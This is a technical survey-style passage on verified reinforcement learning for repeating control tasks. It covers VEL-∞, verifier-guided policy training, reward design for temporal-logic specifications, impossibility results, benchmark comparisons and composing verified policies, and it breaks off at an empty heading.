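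The algorithm ensures that the edge closing a cycle ends inside the region where the cycle's first edge starts. By the time the search trains the closing edge, it has already processed the vertex where the cycle began, and it does not shrink the region of a processed vertex. In a cycle with only one edge, the region can still shrink, because the algorithm marks a vertex as processed only after handling its outgoing edges. That shrinking is harmless because the verifier has proved that the policy takes every state in the original region into the smaller one.

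None of Wang and Zhu's eight benchmark specifications has the gap. In each, the only vertex with two incoming edges is the one where a cycle begins. The gap also does not affect the soundness theorem, because the theorem assumes that every edge on the path has been verified against the final regions.

A simple fix is to check the chosen path again at the end and retrain any edge that no longer ends inside the next edge's precondition. Alternatively, the algorithm could choose the best route into a region first, then shrink the region to that route's final box. DiRL does something similar with sampled states, training the edges that leave a region only on states that the best route into that region reaches.

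### Invariants for a cycle and for a single step

The invariants in earlier sections had to contain the state at every step. Region A in the shuttle does not, because the state leaves A on the way to B and returns only at the end of the lap. The interval from −0.1 to 1.1 contains the state at every step, because an outward step from anywhere in it leads to a state between 0.43 and 1.07, and a return step leads to one between −0.07 and 0.57.

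The interval invariant proves that the state stays between −0.1 and 1.1, even if the controller switches legs at random, but it does not prove that the shuttle ever reaches B. The cyclic argument proves that the state keeps returning to A. Because the containment alone does not limit where the state goes in between, VEL-∞ checks the safety constraint separately at every step of every leg.

A cyclic proof can also be written as an every-step proof by adding the leg and the step number to the state. The shuttle has five reachable sets on each leg before the next switch. If each set has a label such as "outward leg, step 3", every set leads into the next, and the last leads back to the first. The ten labelled sets together form an ordinary inductive invariant if the controller switches after exactly five steps.

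*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* also built invariants from reachable sets, but did not fix in advance where the sequence of sets would close. VEL-∞ takes the closing point from the specification and tries to train a policy that closes the sequence there.

Control theorists study a related property called recurrence. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) defines a set as recurrent if every run that starts in it keeps coming back. Every invariant set is recurrent, but runs may leave a recurrent set for a while. The paper uses recurrence because a subset of an invariant set, or even a close approximation of one, may not be invariant.

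*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that a recurrent set can consist of separate pieces, and that the system's motion does not have to point inwards everywhere on the set's boundary. The shuttle's regions A and B together form such a set, and the state crosses the gap between them on every leg.

Guaranteeing that a run eventually returns to a set is not enough for safety, because the run could travel arbitrarily far before returning. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore puts a time limit on each return. If the set is closed and bounded, this limit can be used to bound how far a run goes between visits. VEL-∞ also has a time limit, which is the sum of the horizons around the cycle. It computes boxes for the states between visits as well, which usually gives a much tighter bound than the time limit alone.

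A proof can also compromise between checking an invariant at every step and checking it once per cycle. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) lets a barrier function rise by up to ε in one step, as long as it is no higher after *k* steps than before them. With ε = 0.1 and *k* = 3, a function that starts at or below zero can reach at most 0.2 between checks, so the system is safe if every unsafe state has a value above 0.2. With *k* = 1, the conditions reduce to those of an ordinary barrier certificate. A larger *k* allows functions that would fail a check at every step, but the certificate still proves only safety.

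## How is a policy trained until it can be verified?

A proof for an endless task needs a verified policy for every leg, and ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to produce one. In the nine-room task, Wang and Zhu trained a network for the leg that closes the cycle, from room (2,2) back to room (3,2), but the agent it controlled hit a wall. Their method, VEL-∞, therefore fits a much simpler policy to the network's behavior and adjusts that policy until the verifier can prove it correct for the leg. Other methods train directly on the verifier's output or limit how finely the policy can distinguish states.

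### Why well-trained networks fail the check

A network may fail verification because it is wrong from a few starting states, which barely affect its average return.

A policy may also be right in every state but too hard for a verifier to bound. For example, if a network outputs −0.5x + 10 ReLU(x) − 10 ReLU(x), the last two terms cancel and the action is always −0.5x. But a verifier might bound each neuron separately for *x* between −1 and 1, using the fact that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. It can then conclude only that the action is within 5(x + 1) of −0.5x, which allows an error of 10 at x = 1. Real networks rarely cancel this neatly, but training on reward does nothing to discourage large weights that nearly offset each other.

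Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) produced this effect on purpose in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. They trained two policies to set the speed and turning rate of a unicycle, a simple vehicle, and put 80 times as much weight on keeping the reachable sets small when training the second. Sampled runs of the two policies looked almost identical, but the computed reachable sets were much tighter for the second.

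Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, point out a third cause. A simulator usually records the state only at control steps, while a verifier for a continuous system also checks the motion between those steps. Unsafe states between steps never appear in the training data, so the learner cannot learn to avoid them.

### Turning a region into a reward

VEL-∞ handles each leg with a procedure called TrainVerify, which uses a loss to measure how far a state is from satisfying a condition. For one inequality A·s ≤ b, the loss is the amount by which A·s exceeds b, or zero if it does not. For two conditions joined by "and", the loss is the larger of their losses, and for "or" it is the smaller. The loss is zero exactly when the condition holds.

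For example, suppose Mountain Car must arrive at a position *p* of at least 0.45 with a velocity *v* of at most 0.02. The loss is

L = max(0.45 − p, v − 0.02, 0).

At p = 0.40 and v = 0.03, the position is off by 0.05 and the velocity by 0.01, so the loss is the larger error, 0.05. Slowing to 0.02 would not change it. At p = 0.45 and v = 0.03, only the velocity is off, so the loss is 0.01 and slowing down reduces it. Because the formula compares a position error with a velocity error, the choice of units affects which one the learner works on first.

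The reward at each step is c₁ times the target loss plus c₂ times the safety loss, where both constants are negative, so the best possible reward is zero. The balance between the constants matters because the safety loss can be small even for a serious violation. For example, if there is a wall between x = 1.0 and x = 1.2, a safe state satisfies x ≤ 1.0 or x ≥ 1.2, so the safety loss in the middle of the wall is only 0.1. A state one room away from the target has a target loss of about 1. A point that moves 0.1 per step accumulates a total safety loss of about 0.1 while crossing the wall. With equal constants, this reduces the total reward less than one extra step on a detour would.

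Wang and Zhu train the network with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards randomness in the actions so that the policy keeps exploring. Any other deep reinforcement-learning algorithm would also work. Training episodes start from states spread evenly over the region where the previous leg provably ends. After training, they estimate the horizon H from test episodes.

### One linear rule per step

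The policy that VEL-∞ verifies has the form

πθ(s, t) = θw(t)ᵀs + θb(t).

At step *t* of the leg, each action variable is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, and every step has its own weights and constants. With six state variables and two action variables, that makes 14 numbers per step.

Each of these linear rules has to match the network only on the states that the system can reach at that step. A single linear rule for all states would usually match it poorly. For example, if the network's action were x², the best straight line would be off by up to 0.5 over the interval from −1 to 1, but by at most 0.005 over an interval of width 0.2.

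Linear rules also make verification easier. Wang and Zhu compute reachable sets with Taylor models, and a linear rule only multiplies these by constants and adds them. The policy therefore, unlike a neural network, needs no polynomial approximation of its own.

### Imitation under a constraint

TrainVerify searches for the weights that bring the linear policy's actions closest to the network's while still allowing the verifier to prove the leg. A verdict of "proved" or "not proved" does not show which way to change the weights, so the procedure uses the loss again. For each box in the edge check, it finds the worst loss for the condition that the box must satisfy. The largest of these losses is the leg's violation, and if it is zero, the leg is proved.

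Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, had already developed a solver for this kind of problem as part of a system called VELM, which learns its model of the environment from data. The solver minimises

imitation error + λ × violation.

In each iteration, the solver moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers this sum, then raises λ in proportion to the remaining violation. As long as the proof fails, the violation counts for more in each iteration. The solver returns a policy only when the violation is zero and the imitation error has settled.

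Flow*, the tool that computes the reachable sets, does not provide gradients, so the solver estimates them. It runs the verifier on two versions of the weights, one with a small random change added and one with the same change subtracted. The difference between the two violations shows whether the change helps.

A small change to the policy may be enough, as in the shuttle example from the previous section. Suppose the network moves the state half of the remaining distance to 1 at each step, and the leg must end within 0.1 of 1 after four steps. The linear policy is u = k(1 − x). An exact copy of the network has k = 0.5, and its last box extends down to 0.894, which violates the limit of 0.9 by about 0.006. The violation is 0.0125 with k = 0.49 and 0.0004 with k = 0.51, so the solver raises *k*. At k = 0.52 every run ends within 0.095 of 1 and the violation is zero. The new policy's action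 differs from the network's by at most 0.022.

In this example, the original policy actually misses the target in the worst case. The solver would do the same if the violation came only from loose bounds, because its method does not depend on the cause. In the nine-room task, the solver turned the network that hit the wall into a policy that provably completes the leg.

VELM averages the imitation error over states that the linear policy visits, while the formula for VEL-∞ averages it over states that the network visits. The second average can miss errors in states that only the linear policy reaches. This can make the linear policy a less faithful copy of the network, but the proof still covers those states.

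### Training on the verifier's output

Earlier methods trained the policy on the verifier's output alone, without imitation. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how far the reachable set was from the unsafe set and the target, or how much it overlapped them. They estimated gradients by changing the controller's parameters slightly in both directions and recomputing the reachable set each time. The controllers were tiny. For cruise control they used a linear rule with two parameters, and for the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable test system, they used a network with one hidden layer of two neurons.

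They compared the results with LQR, a standard way to design linear controllers, and with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using 500 random starting states for each controller.

| System | Method | Updates | Safe runs | Runs that reach the target | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | LQR | – | 73% | 27% | Unsafe |
| Cruise control | DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | Unknown |
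| Cruise control | Verifier in the loop | 62 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| Oscillator | DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | Unknown |
| Oscillator | Verifier in the loop | 65 | 100% | 100% | Proved for part of the starting set |

Training needs few updates, but each one is slow because it requires reachability computations. In another version of the oscillator experiment, training took about 55 updates of 86 seconds each. Tighter bounds reduced this to about 40 updates but increased the time per update to 115 seconds, so the total time was nearly the same, at well over an hour.

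The target measure rewarded any overlap between the reachable set and the target, which does not guarantee that every run reaches the target. After training, Wang and colleagues therefore divided the starting set into pieces and kept those for which the verifier could prove the whole specification. This left 60% of the starting set for the oscillator controller in the table, compared with all of it for a controller trained with a different distance measure.

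Two years later, the system VEL applied similar gradient estimates to the same worst-case violation that TrainVerify uses. Its policies are short programs that choose between linear rules. For the oscillator, the program tests whether 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 is at least zero. One rule steers around the obstacle, and the other takes the oscillator to the target. A sigmoid blends the two rules near the boundary so that small changes in the parameters have gradual effects.

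Reinforcement learning produced the first version of each program. The oscillator program reached its target in extensive simulations, but the verifier could not confirm that it always would because the computed sets kept growing. VEL found a verified version in 26 seconds. It produced verified programs for all 14 benchmarks, and seven of those programs needed no adjustment after reinforcement learning. Checking the final program took less than ten seconds in 12 cases, which makes it practical to run the verifier repeatedly during training.

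### Bounds with exact gradients

Estimating gradients from random changes works well for a handful of parameters but becomes noisy for a large network. Verifiers such as CROWN compute their bounds with ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so neural-network training software can instead calculate how each bound changes with each weight.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains networks on both reward and a penalty calculated from bounds on position. If an obstacle occupies the interval from *a* to *b* and the computed positions range from *l* to *u*, the penalty is max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0). For an obstacle between 1.0 and 1.2 and computed positions from 0.8 to 1.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the upper bound falls to 1.0, the penalty is zero.

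Bounds over many steps are loose at first, so training begins with safety for one step and gradually extends the horizon. The algorithm stores the starting regions that came close to an obstacle at earlier steps and keeps training on them, so that training for step 20 does not undo what was achieved for step 10. It also trains several steps ahead, because a drone that is safe for ten steps may by then be flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it at step 11.

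On five driving and drone tasks, the resulting controllers had verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of the best earlier methods. The environment's dynamics had to be modeled as a ReLU network, which can approximate many physical systems, but the proof does not cover the approximation error.

Chaudhury and colleagues removed the reward. Their training loss depends only on the computed sets, with terms that move the sets towards the target, keep them away from obstacles and make them smaller. On the Van der Pol oscillator, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier approach that estimates gradients numerically.

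Their unicycle experiment also shows that a simpler policy is not always easier to verify. A single linear rule with eight parameters avoided the obstacles in sampled runs, but its computed sets overlapped one obstacle. A network with 1,170 parameters reached the target in 24 steps, and its computed sets overlapped neither obstacle. VEL-∞ avoids some of this difficulty by using a different linear rule at every step.

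Another term in the loss penalizes sets that keep moving. In one run, the set at step 23 lay inside the set at step 22, so the set at step 22 was an inductive invariant. That set was about 5.5 units long, but the target was one unit long. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle stays near the target, but not that it stays inside it.

These terms are penalties, so training can end with a policy that still violates the specification. As with VEL-∞, the guarantee comes from the final check.

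### Training on boxes of states

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) changes the policy's input instead. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network only the bounds of the box that contains the current state, so the network chooses the same action everywhere in a box. The network is still trained on reward with standard algorithms.

To verify the policy, the method computes where that one action can take the states in each box and draws an arrow to every box they might enter. In Mountain Car, for example, a box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02 leads to positions from 0 to 0.22, so the car may stay in the same range of positions or move into the next one. The boxes and arrows form a finite graph, and a model checker can determine whether every path through it satisfies the specification.

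If the check fails, the model checker returns boxes where it failed. The method cuts these boxes into smaller ones and resumes training, so the network can choose different actions in each smaller box. To limit the number of boxes, the method cuts only along variables that appear in the specification.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and specification on six control tasks, and their method verified all 16. When the networks were trained conventionally, the tool Verisig 2.0 verified eight. Verisig could not handle the specification in six of the other eight cases, which makes the comparison less one-sided. But simulations of the conventionally trained networks found real violations in three cases. The average reward was higher with boxes in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two.

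Since the network's output on a box is a single known action, the size of the network hardly affects verification. Enlarging the Mountain Car network from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised the time per check from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's time on the conventional networks rose from 46 seconds to over an hour. The number of state variables matters much more. A check took about 1.2 seconds for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 54 minutes for the cart-pole, which has four. The method also assumes that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, so its proofs do not cover disturbances, which VEL-∞ includes.

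### What the simpler policy loses

A linear rule cannot reproduce a sharp change in behavior across a wide set of states. Suppose a network brakes only when the car ahead is closer than 10 metres, and the gap at step 8 can be anywhere from 5 to 20 metres. A linear rule that brakes hard at 5 metres will usually also brake a little at 12 metres. Imitation also treats all differences between actions alike, so the solver may accept a difference that greatly reduces reward in order to remove one that barely affects it.

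The linear policy also depends on the step number, whereas a network that takes only the state as input responds the same way whenever the system reaches that state. The linear policy applies its tenth rule at step 10, and the proof covers that rule only for states the system can reach by then. The rules end at step H.

VELM avoids most of these losses by keeping the network and using the linear policy as a shield, as Zhu and colleagues did with their programs. This shield uses the linear policy's reachable sets instead of an invariant. It accepts the network's action only if every next state the model allows lies inside one of the sets for the steps up to and including the next one. In ten tasks, the shield overrode between 1% and 49% of the network's actions. The highest rate was for a seven-variable model of a molecular network whose starting states lie close to the unsafe region. In most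 tasks, the shielded network earned about as much reward as one trained without safety restrictions.

VEL-∞ could not use this shield as it is, because the shield keeps the system safe but does not guarantee that it reaches the target. The network may keep choosing actions that lead back to sets from earlier steps. A stricter shield would require the next state to lie in the set for exactly the next step. Every run would then reach the target by step H, but the shield would probably override the network more often. VEL-∞ instead runs the linear policies alone.

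### When no policy passes

None of these methods is certain to find a verifiable policy. VEL can converge to a program whose violation is still above zero. Wang and colleagues had a different problem when they tried to train a network for 75 steps of cruise control. The car has to brake first and then accelerate, which requires a policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state. The computed sets became so loose that changing the network's parameters did not affect them, so the gradient estimate could not guide training. They solved this by using a network for the first six steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

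A leg may be possible even if training fails to produce a verified policy for it. The horizon may be too short, since VEL-∞ estimates it from the network and the linear policy may need more steps. The starting region may also be too large for one policy. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* handles this by keeping each controller for the starting states where its proof succeeds and training another for the rest. VEL-∞ could do the same within a leg if every controller ends inside the same postcondition. Discarding the difficult starting states instead is harder in a cycle, because the previous leg must then provably end inside the smaller region.

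As printed, TrainVerify stops the solver only when it succeeds, and the graph search cannot try another edge before then. One impossible leg would therefore block the whole search, even if the specification offered another route through an "or". A time limit would fix this if the search treated any leg that exceeded it as missing from the graph. The algorithm might then miss a route that exists, but any controller it returned would still have a complete proof.

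## Can reward alone teach a task that never ends?

VEL-∞ uses reward only to train the separate legs of a task, and uses proofs to join them into an endless loop. A simpler approach is to define one reward for the whole task and let a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximise it. Some policies trained this way complete many laps, but the rewards measure something slightly different from endless success, and without extra assumptions no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a fixed number of samples.

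### Turning a specification into a reward

An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so in the shuttle task it needs memory for the same reason the controller does. A Büchi automaton can provide that memory. It is a small graph whose current vertex records the run's progress through the task. Some vertices are accepting, and a run satisfies the specification if it visits an accepting vertex infinitely often. For the shuttle, the automaton waits for B, then for A, and each return to A is an accepting visit. The learner receives the automaton's current vertex along with the system's state and earns one point per accepting visit.

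*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first model-free method for ω-regular specifications, which include everything LTL can express. Model-free methods learn from experience without estimating the environment's transition probabilities. Hahn and colleagues turned the endless task into one of reaching a target with the highest possible probability, which standard algorithms can handle.

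In the nine-room task, the learner earns one point per lap, and a lap takes about 40 steps even for a perfect policy, so a learner that starts with random moves may never earn a point. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CyclER, which gives partial credit for progress through the automaton. Suppose a robot must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region, and in one episode it reaches red and then green. It has completed two of the three stages on the route "red, green, yellow", for a credit of 2/3, and one of the two stages on the route "red, then green and yellow together", for a credit of 1/2. CyclER compares the routes after the episode and gives credit for the best one, so the robot earns 2/3 instead of nothing.

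Two older methods, TLTL and BHNR, base the reward on how close the run comes to satisfying the formula. VEL-∞ does something similar for a single leg, where the distance to one target is a useful guide. Shah and colleagues found that for endless tasks with several goals in any order, such scores often have little relation to whether the robot completes laps.

### Why discounting and restarts fit badly

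Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step so that the total reward for an endless task stays finite. Discounting makes early success worth more than late success, although the specification requires only that success come eventually.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which discounting changes the best policy. A robot has to reach a goal, where it stays and earns one point per step. A shortcut gets it there in one step half the time and otherwise leads into a trap. A slow route has no trap, but at each step the robot gets through with a small probability ε. The slow route is better because the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, however, the expected return is 49.5 for the shortcut and 8.9 for the slow route.

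The slow route has the higher return only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers this threshold to 0.0001, so the slow route now has the higher return, but it would not if ε were 0.00001. The right γ depends on a probability that the designer does not know. High values of γ also make learning slower and less stable, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026).

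Most algorithms also train in episodes and return the system to a starting state after each one. If a lap takes 40 steps and an episode lasts 200, each episode ends after five laps. A policy that gains a little speed on every lap and crashes on the eighth would get the same reward as one that runs forever.

Removing the restarts causes a different problem. Suppose the task is to eventually stay either inside a region forever or outside it forever. The automaton that Kazemi and colleagues use for this task must commit to one option and cannot switch afterwards, so in a single unbroken run the learner can never try the other. Restarting the episode hides this problem because it also resets the automaton.

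### What no learner can guarantee

Jothimurugan and colleagues review two impossibility results. The first generalises the shortcut example. For some specifications, a designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot choose a discounted reward and a γ that work in every environment, even if the reward has memory.

The second result covers every learning algorithm, with or without rewards. An algorithm is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance. This number may depend on the size of the state and action sets and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. No PAC algorithm exists even for the specification "eventually reach the goal".

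Suppose a robot faces a door. It can push that door forever, or walk through a one-way gate to a second door and push that one forever. One door is locked. The other leads to the goal and opens with probability *x* at each push. If *x* is one in a billion, a learner that pushes each door a million times has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing either one open, so it almost certainly has no evidence about which door is locked. If it always picks the same door, it succeeds with probability 1 when the other door is locked and never succeeds when the door it picks is locked. Choosing at random raises its success probability in the worse case to only about one half. More samples would help with this *x*, but the same argument applies to a smaller one.

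The difficulty comes from having no time limit. If the robot had only 1,000 steps, a door that opens once in a billion pushes would be almost as useless as a locked one, so choosing the wrong door would hardly matter. PAC algorithms exist for a specification if and only if it can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

Extra information about the environment, such as which transitions are possible or a lower bound on their probabilities, can also restore the guarantee. For instance, if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, 459 failed pushes are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that a door is locked.

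Neither result applies to VEL-∞ because it starts from known dynamics and a known range of disturbances. It also does not guarantee that training will succeed, only that any policy it returns is correct in the model.

### Averaging over an endless run

A learner can instead maximise the average reward per step over an infinitely long run. In the shortcut example, the average is 0.5 for the shortcut and 1 for the slow route, however small ε is, because a finite delay doesn't affect a long-run average. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that every ω-regular specification can be turned into an average-reward problem, using a reward with finite memory, so that any policy optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the specification. This is compatible with the second impossibility result, because a learner can approach an optimal policy in the limit without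 ever being able to tell how close it is.

Kazemi and colleagues designed a reward for learning in a single run without restarts. The learner earns one point per accepting step. For a penalty, it can reset the automaton at any time without moving the robot, which lets it switch after committing to the wrong option. The penalty has to be large enough that the learner gains nothing by resetting forever. If a policy resets on 1% of steps and loses 100 points each time, it loses one point per step on average, which is more than it can earn on the other steps.

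They proved that a standard average-reward algorithm then converges to an optimal policy, given a suitable penalty, if the problem meets two conditions. First, the environment must have finitely many states, and some policy must lead from each state to every other. This rules out the shortcut example because of its trap. Second, no finite stretch of behavior can be enough to violate the specification. This allows "circle the four rooms forever" but rules out "never hit a wall", which a single collision violates permanently. The closest specification allowed is "eventually stop hitting walls". For a repeating reach-avoid task, the theorem therefore covers the repetition but not the safety requirement.

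A long-run average can also miss failures that become rarer over time. Suppose the task is to eventually stay in a region forever, and a policy leaves after one step, returns for two steps, leaves, returns for three, and so on. It never settles, but its long-run average is the same as if it had stayed. The theorem avoids this problem by considering only policies that depend on the current states of the system and the automaton, since these policies can't count ever longer visits.

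Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten environments with between 4 and 2,592 states. For each environment, they tried 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps without restarts. In every environment, at least one combination produced a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1. Two earlier methods based on discounting failed with all 200 combinations in many of the environments. When the earlier methods could use restarts, they were slower than the new method in some environments and faster in others. On a small grid, the new method took 1 second and the earlier methods took 10 and 20 seconds. On a larger grid, the new method took 16 seconds and the earlier methods took about 3 seconds.

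### Discounting by visit

Eventual discounting keeps the discount but applies it to visits instead of time steps. With a discount of 0.95, the first goal visit is worth 1 point, the second 0.95, the third 0.95², and so on, however long the robot takes between them. A policy that succeeds forever scores

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

This solves the problem with the shortcut, which now scores 10 on average, while the slow route scores 20 for any ε. (In Shah and colleagues' version of the formula, the first visit is worth only 0.95, so the maximum is 19.)

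The score is much less sensitive to what happens later in the run. A policy that makes 50 visits and then crashes scores

20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5.

The first policy loses only 1.5 points for failing the task. A second policy that runs forever 90% of the time and never reaches the goal otherwise has an average score of 18, which is lower than the first policy's score even though the first never satisfies the specification. With a discount of 0.99, the first policy scores 39.5 and the second scores 90, but a policy that crashes after 500 visits would score 99.3. As with ordinary discounting, the right discount depends on the environment.

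Rare random failures are even harder to detect. A policy with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing before each visit is certain to crash eventually, but its average score with a discount of 0.95 is still 19.6.

### VEL-∞ and five other methods

Wang and Zhu used this score, with a discount of 0.95, to compare VEL-∞ with five other methods on eight specifications in six environments.

| Environment | Task |
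|---|---|
| 9Rooms | Visit one room, then circle four others without hitting a wall |
| 16Rooms | Follow either of two circuits without hitting a wall |
| Mountain Car | Drive back and forth between two hilltops |
| FlatWorld | Reach the yellow region and stay there |
| FlatWorld | Alternate between the yellow and red regions, avoiding the blue one |
| TORA, a cart on a spring | Reach the equilibrium and stay there |
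| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Reach a hovering position and stay there |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Fly between three positions in turn |

Three of the methods were CyclER, TLTL and BHNR. The fourth, LCER, trains on eventual discounting without partial credit. To learn more from each experience, LCER also replays it as if the automaton had been at a different vertex. The fifth, DiRL, splits tasks into legs as VEL-∞ does but proves nothing about the policies. DiRL can't handle loops, so Wang and Zhu unrolled each "repeat" five times and gave every lap its own policies. If a test run went past five laps, they reused these policies.

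They trained each method with five random seeds. VEL-∞ produced verified policies for all eight specifications and needed the fewest environment steps on all but the first FlatWorld task. That task has no circuit to split into legs, which may have reduced VEL-∞'s advantage, but the TORA and hovering tasks have no circuit either, and VEL-∞ still learned fastest on both.

The score for VEL-∞ stayed flat for most of training, because the controller couldn't complete the task until the last leg had a policy. It then rose quickly above the scores of the other methods. LCER did particularly badly in the two room environments, where the agent has to pass through several rooms before it receives any reward. CyclER, TLTL and BHNR made limited progress despite their more frequent rewards.

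DiRL needed about ten times as many steps as VEL-∞, which Wang and Zhu attribute to the unrolling. In the nine-room task, VEL-∞ trains six policies, while the unrolled version has 21, one for the first room and 20 for the five laps. If every policy took the same number of steps to train, DiRL would need 3.5 times as many steps. Unrolling a loop five times can multiply the number of policies by at most five, so something else probably contributed to the difference.

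In a separate test, Wang and Zhu increased the number of legs in a quadrotor circuit from three to six, and the number of training steps grew roughly linearly. One would expect this if each new leg is about as hard as the others, since VEL-∞ trains them one at a time. An end-to-end learner might do much worse on longer circuits because it must complete more legs before earning a point. The test did not include harder legs or systems with more variables.

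### How fair is the comparison?

Wang and Zhu chose eventual discounting because computing the exact probability that a learned policy succeeds forever is an open problem. The score can show that a policy rarely reaches its goals, and it did for most of the baselines. But even a score near 20 can't establish that a policy will keep reaching them forever. For VEL-∞, that conclusion comes from the proof.

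VEL-∞ also has more information than the other methods. Its verifier uses the equations of the dynamics, while model-free methods learn only from sampled transitions. VEL-∞ can also start training each leg where the previous one ends, while a learner that trains on the whole task has to reach the later legs before it can train on them. Wang and Zhu note that they can split the task this way because they assume a simulator with known dynamics.

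The count of environment steps leaves out verification, which TrainVerify runs repeatedly while it adjusts each linear policy. The conference paper does not report how long these runs took, although training with a verifier in the loop took more than an hour in one earlier system. Total computing time would be a better basis for comparison, because VEL-∞ needs an accurate model in any case, and steps simulated with such a model take little computation. Environment steps are a good measure when each one requires a real robot.

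The experiments also do not show how much of the advantage comes from the proofs. DiRL lacks both verification and loops, so comparing it with VEL-∞ cannot separate their effects. A version of VEL-∞ that trained one policy per leg and closed the loop without proving anything would isolate the effect of the proofs, but Wang and Zhu did not test one.

The baselines' weak results are consistent with what Shah and colleagues found in three environments, one of them a version of FlatWorld with a different task. Two of the environments also offered bonuses unrelated to the task, and the third had small penalties for entering hazard areas. CyclER made only about two accepting visits per test run, even though Shah and colleagues had extended the runs to allow more. LCER made none, and even when trained without the bonuses and penalties, it averaged less than one. TLTL and BHNR also made none in the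 two environments where they were tested.

Newer methods do much better. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on endless tasks, including responding to events, visiting several regions repeatedly and staying in one region. GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time and treats safety as a hard constraint, violated the safety requirement in 0–5% of runs, compared with 3–37% for DeepLTL and 18–56% for GCRL-LTL. In a navigation task with several regions to visit repeatedly, GenZ-LTL averaged about 55 accepting visits in the runs without a violation. These methods handle new specifications without retraining, which VEL-∞ does not attempt. GenZ-LTL's results suggest that splitting a task into subgoals helps even without proofs. However, even no failures in 500 test runs (100 for each of five seeds) would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

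## How does reusing a verified policy differ from retraining?

Splitting a task into legs also lets a designer use one policy in many tasks. A car that has learned to take a right-hand bend should be able to take a similar one without more training if the physics stays the same. This can fail if the car enters the second bend at a speed or angle it never met in training. A verified policy has a precondition and a postcondition, so a designer can check in advance whether one policy can safely follow another. Retraining produces a new policy, which the old proof does not cover.

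### When nobody checks the hand-over

Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured how often unchecked hand-overs between policies fail. They ran a simulated robot arm through chains of three household tasks, with a separate policy for each task. The policies had learned from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and succeeded 79% of the time on average when run alone. Three policies with that success rate would complete about 49% of chains if their successes were independent. On the ten chains with the worst results, the robot completed the first task in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. Over the whole benchmark, the average relative drop in success was 45% with one hand-over and 51% with two.

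The main cause was the state in which earlier policies left the scene. For example, one policy might leave a drawer open when the next had trained only with it closed. In a test on the ten worst chains, moving only the arm back to its usual starting position raised the success rate from 9.8% to 13.2%. Restoring the whole scene raised it to 51.8%, about what independent policies would achieve.

The policy that opened the drawer had completed its task. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes checking a readiness condition for each pair of skills along with the first skill's postcondition. *SkillWeave* (2026) instead steers the robot, at the end of each policy, towards the states in which the next policy's demonstrations began. It compares only the positions of the wrist, arm and hand,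 so it would not detect an open drawer. Neither method proves that the next policy will succeed.

### Checking that one set lies inside another

Suppose a verifier has proved that policy 1 takes every state in P₁ safely to Q₁, and that policy 2 takes every state in P₂ safely to Q₂. If Q₁ lies inside P₂, then running policy 1 followed by policy 2 takes every state in P₁ safely to Q₂. Checking that Q₁ lies inside P₂ only requires comparing the two sets, and does not involve the networks or the physics. If the sets are boxes, the check takes two comparisons per variable. Tony Hoare introduced this way of reasoning for ordinary computer programs in 1969.

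The precondition has to include everything the policy relies on. In the drawer example, the second policy's precondition would require a closed drawer, but the first policy's postcondition would describe an open one, so the check would fail before the robot moved.

A wide precondition makes a policy easier to reuse. But VEL-∞ usually narrows each precondition to the states where the previous leg provably ends, so the policy may be unusable after a different leg.

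### What survives retraining

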